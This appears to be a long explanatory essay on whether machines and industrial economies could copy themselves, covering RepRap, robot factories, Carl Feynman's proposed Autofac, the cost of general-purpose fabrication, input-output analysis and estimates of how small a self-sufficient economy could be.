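In a walking test the robot failed 7.1% of the time, mostly because it could not detect when a step had gone wrong. If that is the rate per step, it has slightly less than a 50% chance of taking ten good steps in a row. A system that has to copy itself many times would need to detect such mistakes or be built so that they matter less. Smith, Kyaw and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly*, designed blocks that slide into position even if the robot misplaces them by about half a lattice cell. Their robots used these blocks to build a small bench and other objects about a metre across, but ordinary fabrication machines made the blocks.

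### RepRap

RepRap, short for Replicating Rapid Prototyper, takes the opposite approach to the modular robots by making parts and leaving the assembly to people. It is a 3D printer that melts plastic filament and lays it down in layers. Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath began the project in about 2004. Jones and colleagues, who include Bowyer, compare the printer to clover, which needs bees to reproduce and rewards them with nectar. Machines can make accurate objects continuously but do badly at tasks that a small child finds easy, so the printer would make a kit of parts and a person would assemble it. The person's reward would be everything else the printer could make.

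The project released its designs under a free licence and required any part the machine could not print to be cheap and widely available. For the first model, Darwin, the builder had to buy steel rods, screws, belts, motors, electronics and a power supply. The builder also needed a "hot end" to melt the plastic, which was a brass nozzle with an electric heater and a temperature sensor.

A commercial printer made the plastic parts for the first Darwin in 2007. That machine printed all but one of the plastic parts for a second Darwin, which made the missing part, a belt tensioner, for itself on 29 May 2008. The second machine worked as well as the first. People set up each machine using adjusting screws and measured with callipers brought in from outside, so accuracy did not decline from one generation to the next.

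How much of itself did RepRap make? The answer depends on what one counts.

| Way of counting | Darwin (2007) | Mendel (second model) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parts, leaving out nuts, bolts and washers | 48% | 48% |
| Number of parts, including them | 13% | Not given |
| Mass, estimated from the volume of plastic | At most 11% | At most 20% |

The mass figures assume that the plastic weighs about 1.25 grams per millilitre. Darwin used 1,200 ml of printed parts in a 14 kg machine, and Mendel used 1,110 ml in a 7 kg machine. The printed share by mass nearly doubled because the rest of the machine got lighter, not because Mendel printed more of itself. The RepRap project's website has used a figure of 70%. Value is harder to measure. One RepRap owner traded the first complete set of parts they printed and sold to other builders for a case of beer, while the materials for a whole Mendel cost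 about €350.

Ed Sells, one of the developers, forecast in the thesis *Towards a self manufacturing rapid prototyping machine* that the share by number could soon reach 67%. With new tools for printing resin, conductive metal and flexible plastic, it might reach 94%. The remaining 6% would include the motors, the heating element and some of the electronics, which the printer needs to move and to melt material. These are vitamin parts, like those of the lunar factories, and Sells did not expect the printer to make them until the "far-future".

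RepRap spread quickly, from four machines at the start of 2008 to about 4,500 two and a half years later, by the developers' estimate. That is roughly one doubling every three months. But the estimate rests partly on sales of electronics kits, and it includes printers that could make RepRap parts but whose own frames were laser-cut. Nobody knows how many of the 4,500 were built from parts printed on another RepRap. Ordinary factories supplied the motors and chips for all of them, so this growth rate is a poor guide to how fast a machine could multiply without such suppliers.

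Self-printing lost its appeal once factories began to sell cheap printers, because it makes little difference to someone who only wants to print things whether the printer can also print its own brackets. Around 2010, the cheapest proprietary machine cost roughly $9,900, so anyone who wanted a printer for a few hundred euros had good reason to find a RepRap owner who could print the parts. But printing the parts for one Mendel took about 58 hours at normal speed, and the buyer still had to find the other parts and assemble everything. Companies such as MakerBot and Bits From Bytes used the open designs but cut the frames with lasers instead.

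Jones and colleagues predicted that even a machine that reproduced poorly would improve by Darwinian selection once released. Printers did improve, but people selected them for price and usefulness rather than for their ability to copy themselves. Self-printing remains in use as a production method. All3DP, a website about 3D printing, describes hundreds of printers at the manufacturer Prusa Research making plastic parts for new printers.

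### Factories that make robots

Industrial robots were helping to make robots long before RepRap. In the 1970s, a Japanese government study proposed a factory that ten people could run instead of about 750, and its stated goals included "self-reproduction", according to Freitas and Merkle. The most famous attempt was Fujitsu Fanuc's robot plant, which opened in January 1981 at a cost of $38 million. It ran unattended for one or two of its three daily shifts. The company planned to produce $300 million of output a year with 200 staff, less than a tenth of the usual number. The plant could not compete on cost and eventually closed.

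FANUC opened a successor factory in April 1998. In one part, a two-armed robot with a 3D camera and six force sensors assembles smaller robots, correcting for parts that are slightly out of place. Another part assembles larger models. Freitas and Merkle conclude that the robots are in effect self-replicating, given a supply of parts. That seems to overstate what the two-armed robot does, since it builds smaller robots rather than copies of itself. The factory as a whole may come closer to self-replication, but it still buys parts and employs people.

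The machine-tool maker Yamazaki Mazak is a better example of a loop, because its automated production lines consist of machine tools and cut components for machine tools. Haas Automation made more than 600 machine tools in October 2000. Its machine shop ran the second shift almost unattended, but its assembly department worked only one shift. This pattern is common in "lights-out" or "dark" factories, which can run without people on the production floor. Cutting metal overnight is fairly easy to automate, but in 2004 people still did most of the wire routing and sensor fitting by hand, as well as most of the design and debugging of automated lines. Some continuous processes were more automated, and a secretive Michelin tyre plant that opened in France in 1994 employed only fifty workers.

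Science Network, a firm that sold small factories in shipping containers, claimed that its $3.2 million assembly plant could make more than 700 kinds of mini-plant, including ones for machine tools, bearings and generators. Freitas and Merkle think it plausible that these mini-plants, operated by people, could together make a second assembly plant, but they found no record that anyone had checked.

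Makers of humanoid robots have revived the idea of machines that build copies of themselves. In early 2025 the American companies Figure and Apptronik each announced plans to use their robots on the production lines that build them. That work could mean carrying trays of parts to human assemblers or assembling a whole robot, so the phrase "robots building robots" doesn't make clear how much of the building the robots would do.

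### What each machine started from

Modular robots can do assembly but need finished modules, while RepRap and the dark machine shops make parts that people mostly have to put together. Moses, Yamaguchi and Chirikjian (2009) tried to combine the two in a "cyclic fabrication system", a network of tools, materials and processes that can produce all or most of its own components. They made some basic manufacturing tools, an electric motor built largely from raw materials, and an arm designed to assemble the same kind of modules it is made from. These were separate experiments, and the system as a whole remained a proposal.

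| Input | Case | Human help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished modules | Penrose blocks, 1957 | Supplying the first pair and the shaking | More pairs in the same order |
| Finished modules | Suthakorn and colleagues, 2003 | Setting up the pieces and stations | A copy made from four pieces |
| Finished modules | Zykov and colleagues, 2005 | Restocking cubes | A copy of a four-cube robot |
| Finished modules | Smith and colleagues, 2024 | Handing over modules, wiring power | A second robot that could help build |
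| Finished modules | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Steering throughout | One copy of each of two robots |
| Bought parts | FANUC, 1998 | Running the factory | Robots, including ones smaller than their assembler |
| Filament and bought parts | RepRap, 2008 | All assembly and adjustment | A working printer, 48% self-made by number of parts |
| Raw stock | Moses and colleagues, 2009 | Running separate experiments | A motor and simple tools, but no full copy |
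| Ore | The world economy | Workers in every industry | More of everything in it |
| Ore | *Empty* | None | *Empty* |

The table has no entry for a system that copies itself from ore without human help. No machine has made a complete copy of itself from raw stock without help either.

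## Can general-purpose fabricators replace specialized industrial processes?

A factory that starts from ore has to copy every machine it uses, so needing fewer kinds of machine helps. NASA's team chose four fabrication processes out of about 300 with this in mind. But a machine that can make almost anything usually makes each thing more slowly and at a higher cost than a machine designed for that one job.

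Gutowski and Sekulic (2011), in *Thermodynamic Analysis of Resources Used in Manufacturing Processes*, show why slowness is expensive. They studied 26 processes, from melting iron to coating microchips. A machine needs some power just to stay ready, for its pumps, heaters and computer, and then some energy for each kilogram it processes. If the standby power is P and the machine gets through r kilograms per second, each kilogram takes

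w = P / r + k

joules, where k is the energy the process itself needs. On one production line for car parts, cutting metal accounted for at most 14.8% of the electricity.

Suppose a machine needs 5 kW to stay ready. If it processes 10 kg an hour, standby power adds 1.8 megajoules per kilogram. At 0.1 kg an hour, roughly the speed of the commercial 3D printers that Metzger and colleagues considered, standby power adds 180 megajoules per kilogram. That is more than eight times the energy steelmakers use to produce a kilogram of steel.

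### A bracket and a bearing

An aluminium bracket is an ordinary part. A factory that wants many of them uses die casting, which forces molten metal into a reusable steel mould. Plaster casting is more versatile, because each mould can have a new shape, but getting the part out destroys the mould. If the tooling for a design costs F and each casting then costs c, a run of n brackets costs

F / n + c

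per bracket. Die casting has the higher F and the lower c. According to *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, plaster is the economical choice for runs of up to about 1,000 parts, or 2,000 if the shape is complicated.

NASA's team guessed that the seed would contain about 1,000 copies of each kind of part. At that number, plaster molds would suit the first copy of the factory, but the next doubling would need 2,000 of each part and the one after that 4,000, so dies would soon be worth making. Generality is therefore most useful in the seed, and a growing industry has good reason to become more specialized.

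Plaster casting is accurate to about 0.1 mm on a small part. That is good enough for most of a bracket, and a milling machine can finish the faces that have to fit other parts. Milling away a kilogram of aluminium takes 0.14 to 0.36 megajoules at the drive motor, while melting a kilogram takes about 1 megajoule.

A metal 3D printer needs no mould, so it should do best on small runs. *Comparing Metal Additive Manufacturing with Conventional Manufacturing Technologies* (2026) reviews 27 cost comparisons. Printing was cheaper in 17, but only one of those results did not depend on special conditions. Eight depended on redesigning the part to use less metal, and six on making only a small batch, usually along with other conditions. According to the review, researchers often study parts that already suit printing, so these results probably make printing look better than it is. Printing typically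 costs more than casting or machining in medium and large batches, according to *Methodology for Cost Estimation using Characteristic Factors in Additive Manufacturing* by Asami, Herzog and colleagues.

Van Sice and Faludi found in *Comparing Environmental Impacts of Metal Additive Manufacturing to Conventional Manufacturing* that printing also has a far higher carbon footprint per kilogram than casting or forging. A printed part can make up for this if it needs much less metal. Laser printers for metal became about ten times faster over a decade, but Gutowski, Cooper and colleagues (2017) report in *Note on the Rate and Energy Efficiency Limits for Additive Manufacturing* that speeds have plateaued. A faster printer now needs proportionally more power, so the energy used per kilogram stays the same.

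A ball bearing is much harder to make than a bracket. The balls in a good one are round to within about a quarter of a micrometre, 1/400 of the error that plaster casting allows. Bearing factories get this accuracy by rolling many balls together between grooved plates with an abrasive. The biggest balls take the most pressure and wear down fastest, until they all match. A general shop could do the same with an attachment on a grinder, though more slowly. It could also replace the balls with a film of pressurized oil that supports the shaft. This design needs no hardened steel, but it needs a pump that keeps running.

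Motors combine several materials that have to work together. In February 2026, MIT News' *3D-printing platform rapidly produces complex electric machines* described a motor that a modified printer made in about three hours from five materials costing about 50 cents. The motor produces straight-line motion, and after printing it needed only to have its magnets magnetized. But *Fully 3D-Printed Electric Motor Manufactured via Multi-Modal, Multi Material Extrusion* (Cañada, Bigelow and Velásquez-García, 2026) reports that it moves at most 318 micrometres, about a third of a millimetre. Its coils produce a field of 2 millitesla, weaker than a typical fridge magnet's. The MIT group has not yet printed a rotary motor, the kind a lathe needs.

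### The Autofac

The most detailed recent proposal for a general-purpose replicator uses old-fashioned metalworking instead of printing. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (Carl Feynman, 2024) describes an "Autofac", a metal shed one metre on each side that weighs about 50 kg. Inside, a two-armed robot 30 cm tall operates a computer-controlled mill and lathe, a tool grinder, an oven for hardening steel, and simple equipment for drawing wire, rolling sheet and winding motors. An AI in a distant data centre runs the shed over Wi-Fi and asks people for help when it gets stuck.

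The Autofac would earn money by making small metal parts to order. Given a 60 kg package of castings, electronics and other supplies, it would build a second Autofac next door. It could do this at least seven times before wearing out.

The machine shop's inputs would be, by weight, 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including copper wire, grinding wheels, insulation and all the electronics. Feynman got these proportions by scaling down the US economy's consumption, so they are only a rough guide to what a machine shop needs. One commenter on the post argues that most of the effort goes into the small non-steel share, and Feynman agrees that those parts are far more valuable per kilogram.

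To estimate the copying time, Feynman treats the whole price of a machine shop, apart from its steel, as the cost of labour. This gives about one year of work for one machinist, and a professional machinist he asked agreed. He then adjusts the figure:

52 weeks × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 ≈ 5 weeks

The Autofac's tools and parts are a fifth of normal size, so a cutter moving at normal speed crosses a part in a fifth of the time. The shed runs around the clock, about four times as many hours as a machinist works. The final factor of two allows for the robot's clumsiness.

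The factor of 1/5 is the most doubtful. Cutting gets faster as parts shrink, but checking a measurement or working out why a part doesn't fit may not. If half of the machinist's year is work that does not speed up, a copy takes about 16 weeks instead of five, and one Autofac becomes about ten in a year instead of a thousand.

Freitas and Merkle find that replication time tends to grow with the fourth root of a replicator's mass, which allows a rough check of Feynman's estimate. Scaling down NASA's 100-ton factory by this rule gives about eight weeks for a 50 kg machine. Another proposed machine, of about 20 kg, was assumed to take about 20 weeks. Nobody has built either machine, so the comparison shows only that Feynman's estimate is more optimistic than earlier ones.

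The Autofac would also use a lot of energy for its size. It would draw 3 kW continuously for five weeks, or about 190 megajoules per kilogram of new Autofac, nine times the energy needed to make the steel.

Feynman would put the first self-replicating machine on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, and expects a thousand machines after one year and a billion after three. By then they would be making their own steel and electricity. Each machine would still need a "starter pack" of about 1 kg of imported parts, so a billion would need a million tonnes.

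### Objections from the shop floor

Modern shops cut steel with tungsten carbide tips, which wear out and are a major expense. When a commenter raised this, Feynman replied that the Autofac would use hardened steel tools, as shops once did. It could soften a blunt tool in its oven, cut a new edge and harden it again. This would work, but other commenters pointed out that the high-speed steel he suggests contains uncommon metals and is difficult to heat-treat, while simpler tool steels wear out faster.

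Commenters also asked how many alloys the shed would stock. Feynman thinks six or so would be enough, because he has often seen machinists make good parts from unidentified scrap. That seems plausible for brackets but less so for motors. A motor's core is a stack of thin steel plates, insulated from each other, and milling each one would take far too long. Feynman agreed that this would be "madness" and pointed out that the Autofac has a machine for rolling sheet. But the shop would still need a quick way to cut plates from the sheet, such as a press with a specially shaped die.

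The most informative objection came from a commenter whose former employer had spent more than ten years trying to fully automate machining. Its robotic cells often ran for six hours or more without help. But operators had to change the cutting tips once or twice a shift, then spend 30 to 60 minutes getting the dimensions right again. Some jobs produced stringy metal shavings that someone had to untangle every 15 minutes. The commenter thinks a system that could make almost any metal part would take 100 to 1,000 years of work by excellent engineers to design, and that even this system wouldn't close the loop.

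Feynman replied that robot arms could do the operators' work, and that engineers would have to fix each software fault only once for every Autofac. For a thousand Autofacs to need no more human help than the first one did, the remaining problems would have to become a thousand times rarer per machine, and on his schedule this has to happen within a year. Feynman called this "a hope and only a hope". He also conceded that the plan is infeasible unless the AI is near or beyond human-level general intelligence. AI has improved enormously since 2024, but no machine shop has yet copied itself without people.

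### Making precise tools with less precise ones

Another commenter asked whether an Autofac could make a 0.8 mm drill bit as accurate as its own. If not, each generation would be slightly worse than the last. Feynman answered that machinists solved this problem between about 1750 and 1840, when they learned to make precise tools with rougher ones.

The classic example is making a flat surface without a flat surface to copy. A machinist takes three rough plates and grinds them against one another in pairs, with fine abrasive between them. Two plates can fit together perfectly without being flat, if one bulges where the other is hollow. With three plates this is impossible. Let a, b and c be the heights of the bulges at some point, with hollows counted as negative. If every pair fits, then

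a + b = 0, b + c = 0 and a + c = 0,

and the only solution is a = b = c = 0. The machinist also turns the plates against each other, so that matching twists wear away too.

A similar method works for a lathe's lead screw, the long thread that moves the cutting tool. The physicist Richard Feynman mentioned it in a 1959 talk about machine shops that build smaller and smaller machine shops, which Freitas and Merkle quote. The machinist runs a nut with abrasive in it back and forth along the screw, reversing the nut from time to time. The nut touches many turns of the thread at once, so it wears down the turns that stick out. Feynman warned that without corrections like this at every stage, the smallest tools would shake too much to do anything useful.

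The first Autofac would need tighter tolerances than full-sized machines, because a part at one-fifth scale can have only one-fifth the error to fit equally well. A shaft that could be off by 0.02 mm in a full-sized lathe could be off by only 0.004 mm in the Autofac's. Later Autofacs would be the same size as their parents, so they would only need to match that accuracy. Precision is therefore no barrier in principle, though grinding and checking the parts adds to the time each copy takes.

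### What the shop would still need from outside

The Autofac's largest input is steel, and here the size of the equipment matters. Suppose a furnace holds a cube of molten iron with sides of length L and density ρ, and each square metre of its surface loses heat at a rate q. The cube has six faces, so each kilogram loses heat at the rate

6qL² / ρL³ = 6q / ρL.

A cube a tenth as wide therefore loses heat ten times as fast per kilogram. If q is 10 kW per square metre, a one-metre cube holds about 7 tonnes and takes almost nine hours to freeze once it has cooled to its melting point. A 10-centimetre cube holds 7 kg and freezes in less than an hour.

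Feynman guesses that the smallest sensible batch of steel is about a cubic metre, and that one mill of that size could supply 15,000 Autofacs. That batch size looks too large for melting scrap. According to Gutowski and Sekulic, foundries use 2.1 to 3.6 megajoules of electricity to melt a kilogram of iron. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* describes a 5 kg furnace that would melt 30 kg an hour on about 30 kW, or 3.6 megajoules per kilogram, which matches the least efficient foundries. Small furnaces can be this efficient because each batch stays hot for only about ten minutes.

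Turning ore into iron takes hours, which gives the heat much longer to escape. In eight hours, the 10-centimetre cube would lose nearly twice the heat needed to melt the iron. Large steelworks also save energy by rolling metal while it is still hot, whereas a general shop that let it cool would have to reheat it.

Chemical plants also benefit from size. A tank with twice the volume needs only about 1.6 times as much wall material, if the wall thickness stays the same. But manufacturers make many drugs and dyes in batches in general-purpose reactors, and a replicating industry could make small amounts of many chemicals the same way. A dedicated plant would be much more efficient for anything the industry needed by the ton, such as lubricant.

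A specialized process can remove a whole stage of work. In a float-glass plant, molten glass spreads out on a bath of liquid tin and comes out flat and smooth, so it needs no grinding or polishing. The plant has to run day and night because the glass would set if it stopped. A general shop could cast rough sheets and then grind and polish them, as glassmakers did before the float process, but it would be slow to make enough glass this way to cover fields of solar panels.

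Some steps in chipmaking are slow however capable the machine is. An insulating layer grows on silicon as oxygen seeps through the oxide that has already formed, so growth slows as the layer thickens. The main way to speed up production is to treat many wafers at once. Depositing very pure silicon for electronics takes about 1,000 megajoules per kilogram, roughly a thousand times the minimum for melting iron. A commenter on Feynman's post notes that even 1980s chips need a couple of dozen exotic, extremely pure materials, so the Autofacs would have to build a complex chemical industry first.

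Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) asks whether a replicator could even insulate its wires and package its chips without organic materials such as plastics. Centauri Dreams' *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026), a reply, quotes a reader from the industry who hopes for a way of "building chips rather than carving them", which nobody has yet developed for this purpose.

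A general shop could therefore take over much of the work of building machines, but much less of the work of making materials. It could still build a lot of the equipment for the plants it couldn't replace.

| Work | Could a general shop do it? | Could it build the equipment? |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting, casting and assembling metal parts | Yes | Yes, except the electronics |
| Bearings and motors | Yes, but slowly | Mostly |
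| Melting scrap | Yes | Mostly, given heat-resistant linings |
| Iron and steel from ore | Not efficiently | Much of the metalwork |
| Flat glass | Small amounts, with a lot of polishing | Much of the metalwork |
| Bulk chemicals | Small batches | Tanks, pipes and pumps, given suitable alloys |
| Chips | No | Frames and simple parts only |

The commenter who had worked in automated machining lists what even a minimal industrial core would need besides metalworking, including circuit boards, plastics, furnace linings, corrosion-resistant coatings and machines that shape metal with electricity, for jobs such as making wire-drawing dies. Each of these needs its own materials and equipment.

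## How large must a self-sufficient industrial economy be?

Makers of circuit boards, furnace linings and wire-drawing dies all have suppliers, which have suppliers of their own. To find the size of a closed loop, one has to follow these chains until no new suppliers appear. Economists record these links in national input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from every other industry.

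### Which industries does the loop need?

The table below describes a hypothetical economy with four industries. Each column lists the inputs, in cents, needed to make one dollar's worth of a product, including wear on the equipment.

| Input | Machine tools | Steel | Electricity | Haircuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tools | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Steel | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Electricity | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
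| Haircuts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A self-sufficient industrial economy must include every industry that supplies its other industries. In a simplified example that starts with machine tools, making them takes steel and electricity, and making steel and electricity takes only machine tools, steel and electricity. The loop therefore closes at three industries. Barbers use steel scissors and electric light, but the loop doesn't include barbering because haircuts are not an input to any of the three.

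The economist Piero Sraffa called a product "basic" if it goes, directly or indirectly, into making every product in the economy. Machine tools, steel and electricity are basic, unlike haircuts. *The Sraffian Economy as an Autocatalytic Set* (Vallès Codina, 2026) compares basic goods to a set of chemicals that help make one another.

The industries on the list must also make more than they use up. The test is whether λ, the largest eigenvalue of the table, is less than 1. In this example λ is easy to find, because each of the first three columns adds up to 40 cents, so λ is 0.4. The surplus, as a fraction of the inputs, is

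R = 1/λ − 1 = 1.5,

which means that 60 cents are left over for every 40 used.

The example leaves out the workers. If steelworkers won't work without haircuts, haircuts are basic after all, as are food and housing, unless robots replace the workers.

The most detailed American input-output table covers about 400 industries, but it records only what each industry uses up during the year. Purchases of machines and buildings count as investment, so an analyst has to add them from other statistics, which are much coarser. The analyst also has to judge which purchases are technically necessary, because companies buy things they could do without. A steelmaker pays for advertising and legal advice, and advertisers and lawyers buy things too, so following every purchase would probably put most of the economy on the list of required industries.

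Grouping products in an input-output table can make unnecessary products look essential and hide missing ones. Merging haircuts and electricity into one row, for example, would make haircuts look essential. Hiding missing products is the more serious error. A country that makes machines for cleaning silicon wafers, but none for printing circuits on them, still has an entry under semiconductor machinery and can look self-sufficient. One row can cover thousands of products, some with a single supplier. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. An input-output table is therefore useful for ruling industries out, but it cannot show that a list of necessary industries is complete.

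### How many people?

Estimates of the minimum population range from about a hundred to a billion, mainly because they answer different questions.

| Estimate | People | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Survival model for Mars | 110 | Stay alive using simple industry |
| Elon Musk's Mars city | At least 1 million | Keep growing after supply ships stop |
| Casey Handmer's Mars city | More than 1 million | Make everything, including computers and rockets |
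| Charles Stross | 100 million to 1 billion | Maintain the technology of 2010 |

**The survival model** compares the hours of work that settlers have available with the hours they need. Suppose a task would take a lone settler r hours a year. If n settlers share the work and equipment, each has to spend

r / n^α

hours on it. The exponent α is higher for tasks that are easier to share. It is 0.7 for making oxygen, since one plant can supply everybody. The total for all tasks falls below the time available once there are 110 settlers.

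These settlers would make iron, glass, ceramics and even solar cells, but the model assumes they do without computers or robots. They would need centuries to build a modern society. The hours and exponents are rough guesses that strongly affect the result. If the exponent α were 0.3 for every task, doubling the hours needed would raise the minimum population tenfold. The model also seems to contain an error that makes the minimum too high. It assumes that sleeping, eating and washing take up 41.7% of people's time, but then calculates working time from that 41.7% instead of the remaining 58.3%. Correcting this gives the settlers 40% more working time, so fewer than 110 would be enough.

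In a different simulation, 22 people could run a Mars habitat, but only with supplies from Earth. Its author, Dr. Berea, told Universe Today that a completely isolated colony probably couldn't exist.

In an extract about modern technology in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, the novelist Stross guesses that civil aviation alone may need half a million specialists, and that designing and building a space suit takes hundreds of people, possibly thousands. To replace people who retire, a specialty with 500 people must train about 20 new ones a year, and it needs people to teach them.

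A simple formula shows how much depends on the size of each specialty. If an economy has K specialties with m people in each, and a fraction w of the population works, the population is

K × m / w.

If an economy has 30,000 specialties and half its population works, it needs 30 million people to have 500 workers in each specialty, but only 300,000 to have five. A small economy has less work in each specialty, so five workers might be enough, but a few deaths or resignations could then leave no one with a particular skill. Nobody knows how few workers most specialties could manage with.

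*How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) says that Stross's upper figure of a billion roughly covers North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones. In response, the post argues that if the world had only a billion people, mostly from rich countries, they would be about 15% poorer. This would reduce their income without a loss of technology.

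In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, the economist John Quiggin (writing as John Q, 2025) uses history to set an upper limit. He points out that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, once made nearly everything a modern economy needed apart from some raw materials, and its population did not reach a billion until 1980. He also estimates that about 600 million people would be enough today, starting with 400 million Americans and adding 200 million for the foreigners who supply them and for those people's own needs. The US population is actually nearer 340 million. The bigger weakness is that he estimates the number of foreign workers from the value of trade, and even a cheap import may be something Americans don't know how to make.

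Little published reasoning supports Elon Musk's target of a million people for a self-sustaining city on Mars. His 2017 paper said that such a city would need at least that many people and take 40 to 100 years to build, according to Fortune (2017). He has since told interviewers that it would also need perhaps a million tons of cargo, and that the real test is whether it could keep growing if the ships stopped coming, as the Washington Examiner reports. That much cargo is one ton per person, whereas rich countries have roughly ten tonnes of steel in use per person, so the city would have to make most of its own structural material.

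Gioino (2026), in *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX*, reports that Musk's pay deal requires a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people, as well as a series of targets for SpaceX's market value. The condition she quotes does not require the colony to be self-sufficient.

**Handmer's estimate** uses a clearer definition of self-sufficiency. In *How To Industrialize Mars*, Handmer (2018) says a self-sufficient city must make everything at least as fast as it breaks. He argues that a thousand people could make anything, given enough time, but thinks self-sufficiency would take more than a million, though he calls the critical number difficult to estimate. His plan supposes that better processes might cut the number from 100 million to one million over four decades. Nearly all the city's workers would come from Earth already trained, so the million leaves out most of the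 child-rearing and education that Stross counts. A city that lost contact with Earth would need people for both.

### Hands, knowledge and customers

People do several different things for an industrial economy, and automation affects each of them differently.

The most obvious is physical work, which robots could take over if they were capable enough.

People also store knowledge. In *Why Information Grows*, the physicist César Hidalgo uses the word "personbyte" for the most that one person can know. A product that requires more knowledge than that takes a team to make, and beyond some size even a company does better to work with other companies than to learn everything itself. This argument explains why complex products need many people, but it doesn't give a minimum number.

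Software changes this part of the problem most. An economy that needs 500 human experts in a field has to train each one, but it can copy a capable AI system onto another computer. This would remove the limit of one personbyte per worker and the need to train 20 people a year. However, a person or an AI system still has to acquire the knowledge first, and much of it is practical know-how that nobody has written down. The copies also need computers, so the loop must still include chip production.

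Finally, a fully automated loop would not have to supply consumers. Their purchases keep large plants busy, however, so without that demand the loop would have to use its plants for its own repair and expansion or leave them partly idle.

Handmer writes that full automation would reduce the critical population to zero, but in 2018 he called such an automated city science fiction. AI has advanced greatly since then, but a loop with no people still needs a steel mill, a chemical industry and a way to make chips.

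### How much equipment?

The minimum efficient scale is the smallest plant size at which a process runs at close to its lowest unit cost, and it is large for many basic materials. Nucor's new steel mill in West Virginia, designed to make about 3 million tons a year, costs more than $3 billion. Shell's chemical complex in Monaca, Pennsylvania, cost about $14 billion and can make 1.6 million tonnes of plastic a year. In 2025 the chipmaker TSMC announced plans to spend $165 billion on a site in Arizona with six chip plants, two packaging plants and a research centre, which implies more than $20 billion for each chip plant. A new plant for older kinds of chip costs less, but can still cost billions of dollars.

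These are efficient sizes for companies that sell to large markets. *How to Industrialize Mars* (2018), a blog version of Handmer's argument, suggests that even Australia's main steelworks, which makes about 3 million tonnes a year, would probably be too small for a self-sustaining Mars city. In a city of a million people, that output would be 3 tonnes per person per year, about 13 times the present world average. Mars might need unusually large amounts of metal for pressurized buildings, but a million people on Earth would need much less.

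Could the loop simply use smaller plants? Engineers often estimate the cost of a plant by assuming that it rises with the 0.6 power of capacity:

C = C₀ × (Q / Q₀)^0.6,

where C₀ and Q₀ are the cost and capacity of an existing plant. By this rule, a steel mill with a hundredth of Nucor's capacity would cost about $190 million instead of $3 billion. Each ton of capacity would cost 6.3 times as much. The rule is not reliable over such a wide range, but it gives an idea of the penalty.

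A loop without competitors could tolerate some of this inefficiency. The Space Review makes the same point about space settlements, which would have to fit industries that operate worldwide into a compact package, and could sacrifice only so much efficiency to do so. Wear sets the limit, because the loop must replace equipment at least as fast as it wears out. To use invented but not unreasonable numbers, suppose that full-sized plants can make half their own value in new equipment each year, while a tenth of their value wears out. If every plant were a hundredth of the normal size and cost 6.3 times as much for its output, the loop would make only 8% of its value each year, less than the 10% it lost to wear. The plants could shrink to about a fiftieth of their normal size before wear exceeded production.

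Some machines, such as those that print circuits on chips, cannot shrink. A small loop would have to leave them idle most of the time or use slower ones. Handmer would start with general workshops and add dedicated plants as demand grows, but this plan relies on importing whatever the workshops are too slow to make.

### What River Rouge still bought

Henry Ford's River Rouge complex is the best-known attempt to put a whole supply web under one owner. When Ford finished it in 1927, it had 16 million square feet of floor space and employed around 100,000 people, according to Farago's (2017) review of Hidalgo's book, *Why Information Grows*. Freitas and Merkle credit the complex with nearly complete closure and say that its rubber came straight from Ford's plantations in Brazil.

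The rubber claim is misleading. Farago reports that Ford's attempt to set up a plantation in the Amazon, on land the size of Connecticut, failed because the company could not transfer its know-how from Michigan, so Ford must have bought most of his rubber from other growers.

Ford's supply chain had other gaps besides rubber. Freitas and Merkle's list of supplies from Ford's own land omits copper for wiring and lead for batteries, and Ford bought many of his machine tools from specialist makers. Freitas and Merkle claim closure only for making and assembling parts, so buying copper doesn't contradict their claim. But a self-copying industry would also need the copper mine and the machine-tool factories.

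At River Rouge, Ford brought a remarkable amount of industry together under one owner. The plant needed 100,000 people to make a few kinds of vehicle, far simpler than today's, and other industries still supplied what was missing. General Motors, which Farago describes as more adaptable, soon overtook Ford. That counts against vertical integration as a business strategy, but not against its feasibility.

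### A rough range

A reasonable estimate for an economy with human workers and roughly today's products is 100 million to a billion people. Historical evidence from the OECD supports the upper end, while the lower end is based on Stross's judgement. A million might be enough with much more automation and simpler products, but nobody has listed the industries in such an economy and shown that a million people could run them.

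The amount of equipment a self-sufficient economy needs can be estimated from American capital per person. American industry's buildings and machinery, together with the public infrastructure it uses, are worth about $34 trillion, or $100,000 per person. At that rate, an economy of 100 million people would need $10 trillion of capital, and one of a million people would need $100 billion. Since $100 billion would barely pay for a few full-sized steel, chemical and chip plants, the million-person economy would need much smaller plants than today's.

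The size of a loop without people can't be estimated from its population, so the other method is to count plants. One plant for each of 400 industries, at an average of $1 billion each, would cost $400 billion. If each industry instead needed separate plants for 25 different processes, the resulting 10,000 plants would cost $10 trillion. Both the average cost and the number of processes are guesses. The range also assumes today's methods and full-sized plants, and it leaves out spare capacity for breakdowns. A loop that used smaller plants, or made several products in the same plant, could cost less than this range.

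Nobody has measured the minimum size, partly because the records are not detailed enough. National input-output tables divide an economy into a few hundred industries at most, while companies keep their supplier lists private and often don't know who supplies their suppliers. The minimum also depends on which products the loop can give up and which processes it can replace, so even a perfect record of today's economy would not settle it. Testing a proposed set of industries would require building all the plants and cutting them off from outside supplies. Governments have sometimes cut whole countries off from trade, but never to test this minimum.

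## What happens to economies cut off from foreign supplies?

Autarky means meeting an economy's needs without foreign trade. No modern country has fully achieved it, but war, sanctions or ideology have pushed several to make at home what they used to buy abroad, a shift economists call import substitution. These cases are the closest thing to experiments in closing an industrial loop, though imperfect ones, because trade or smuggling continued in every case, often in secret.

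### Buying the machines first

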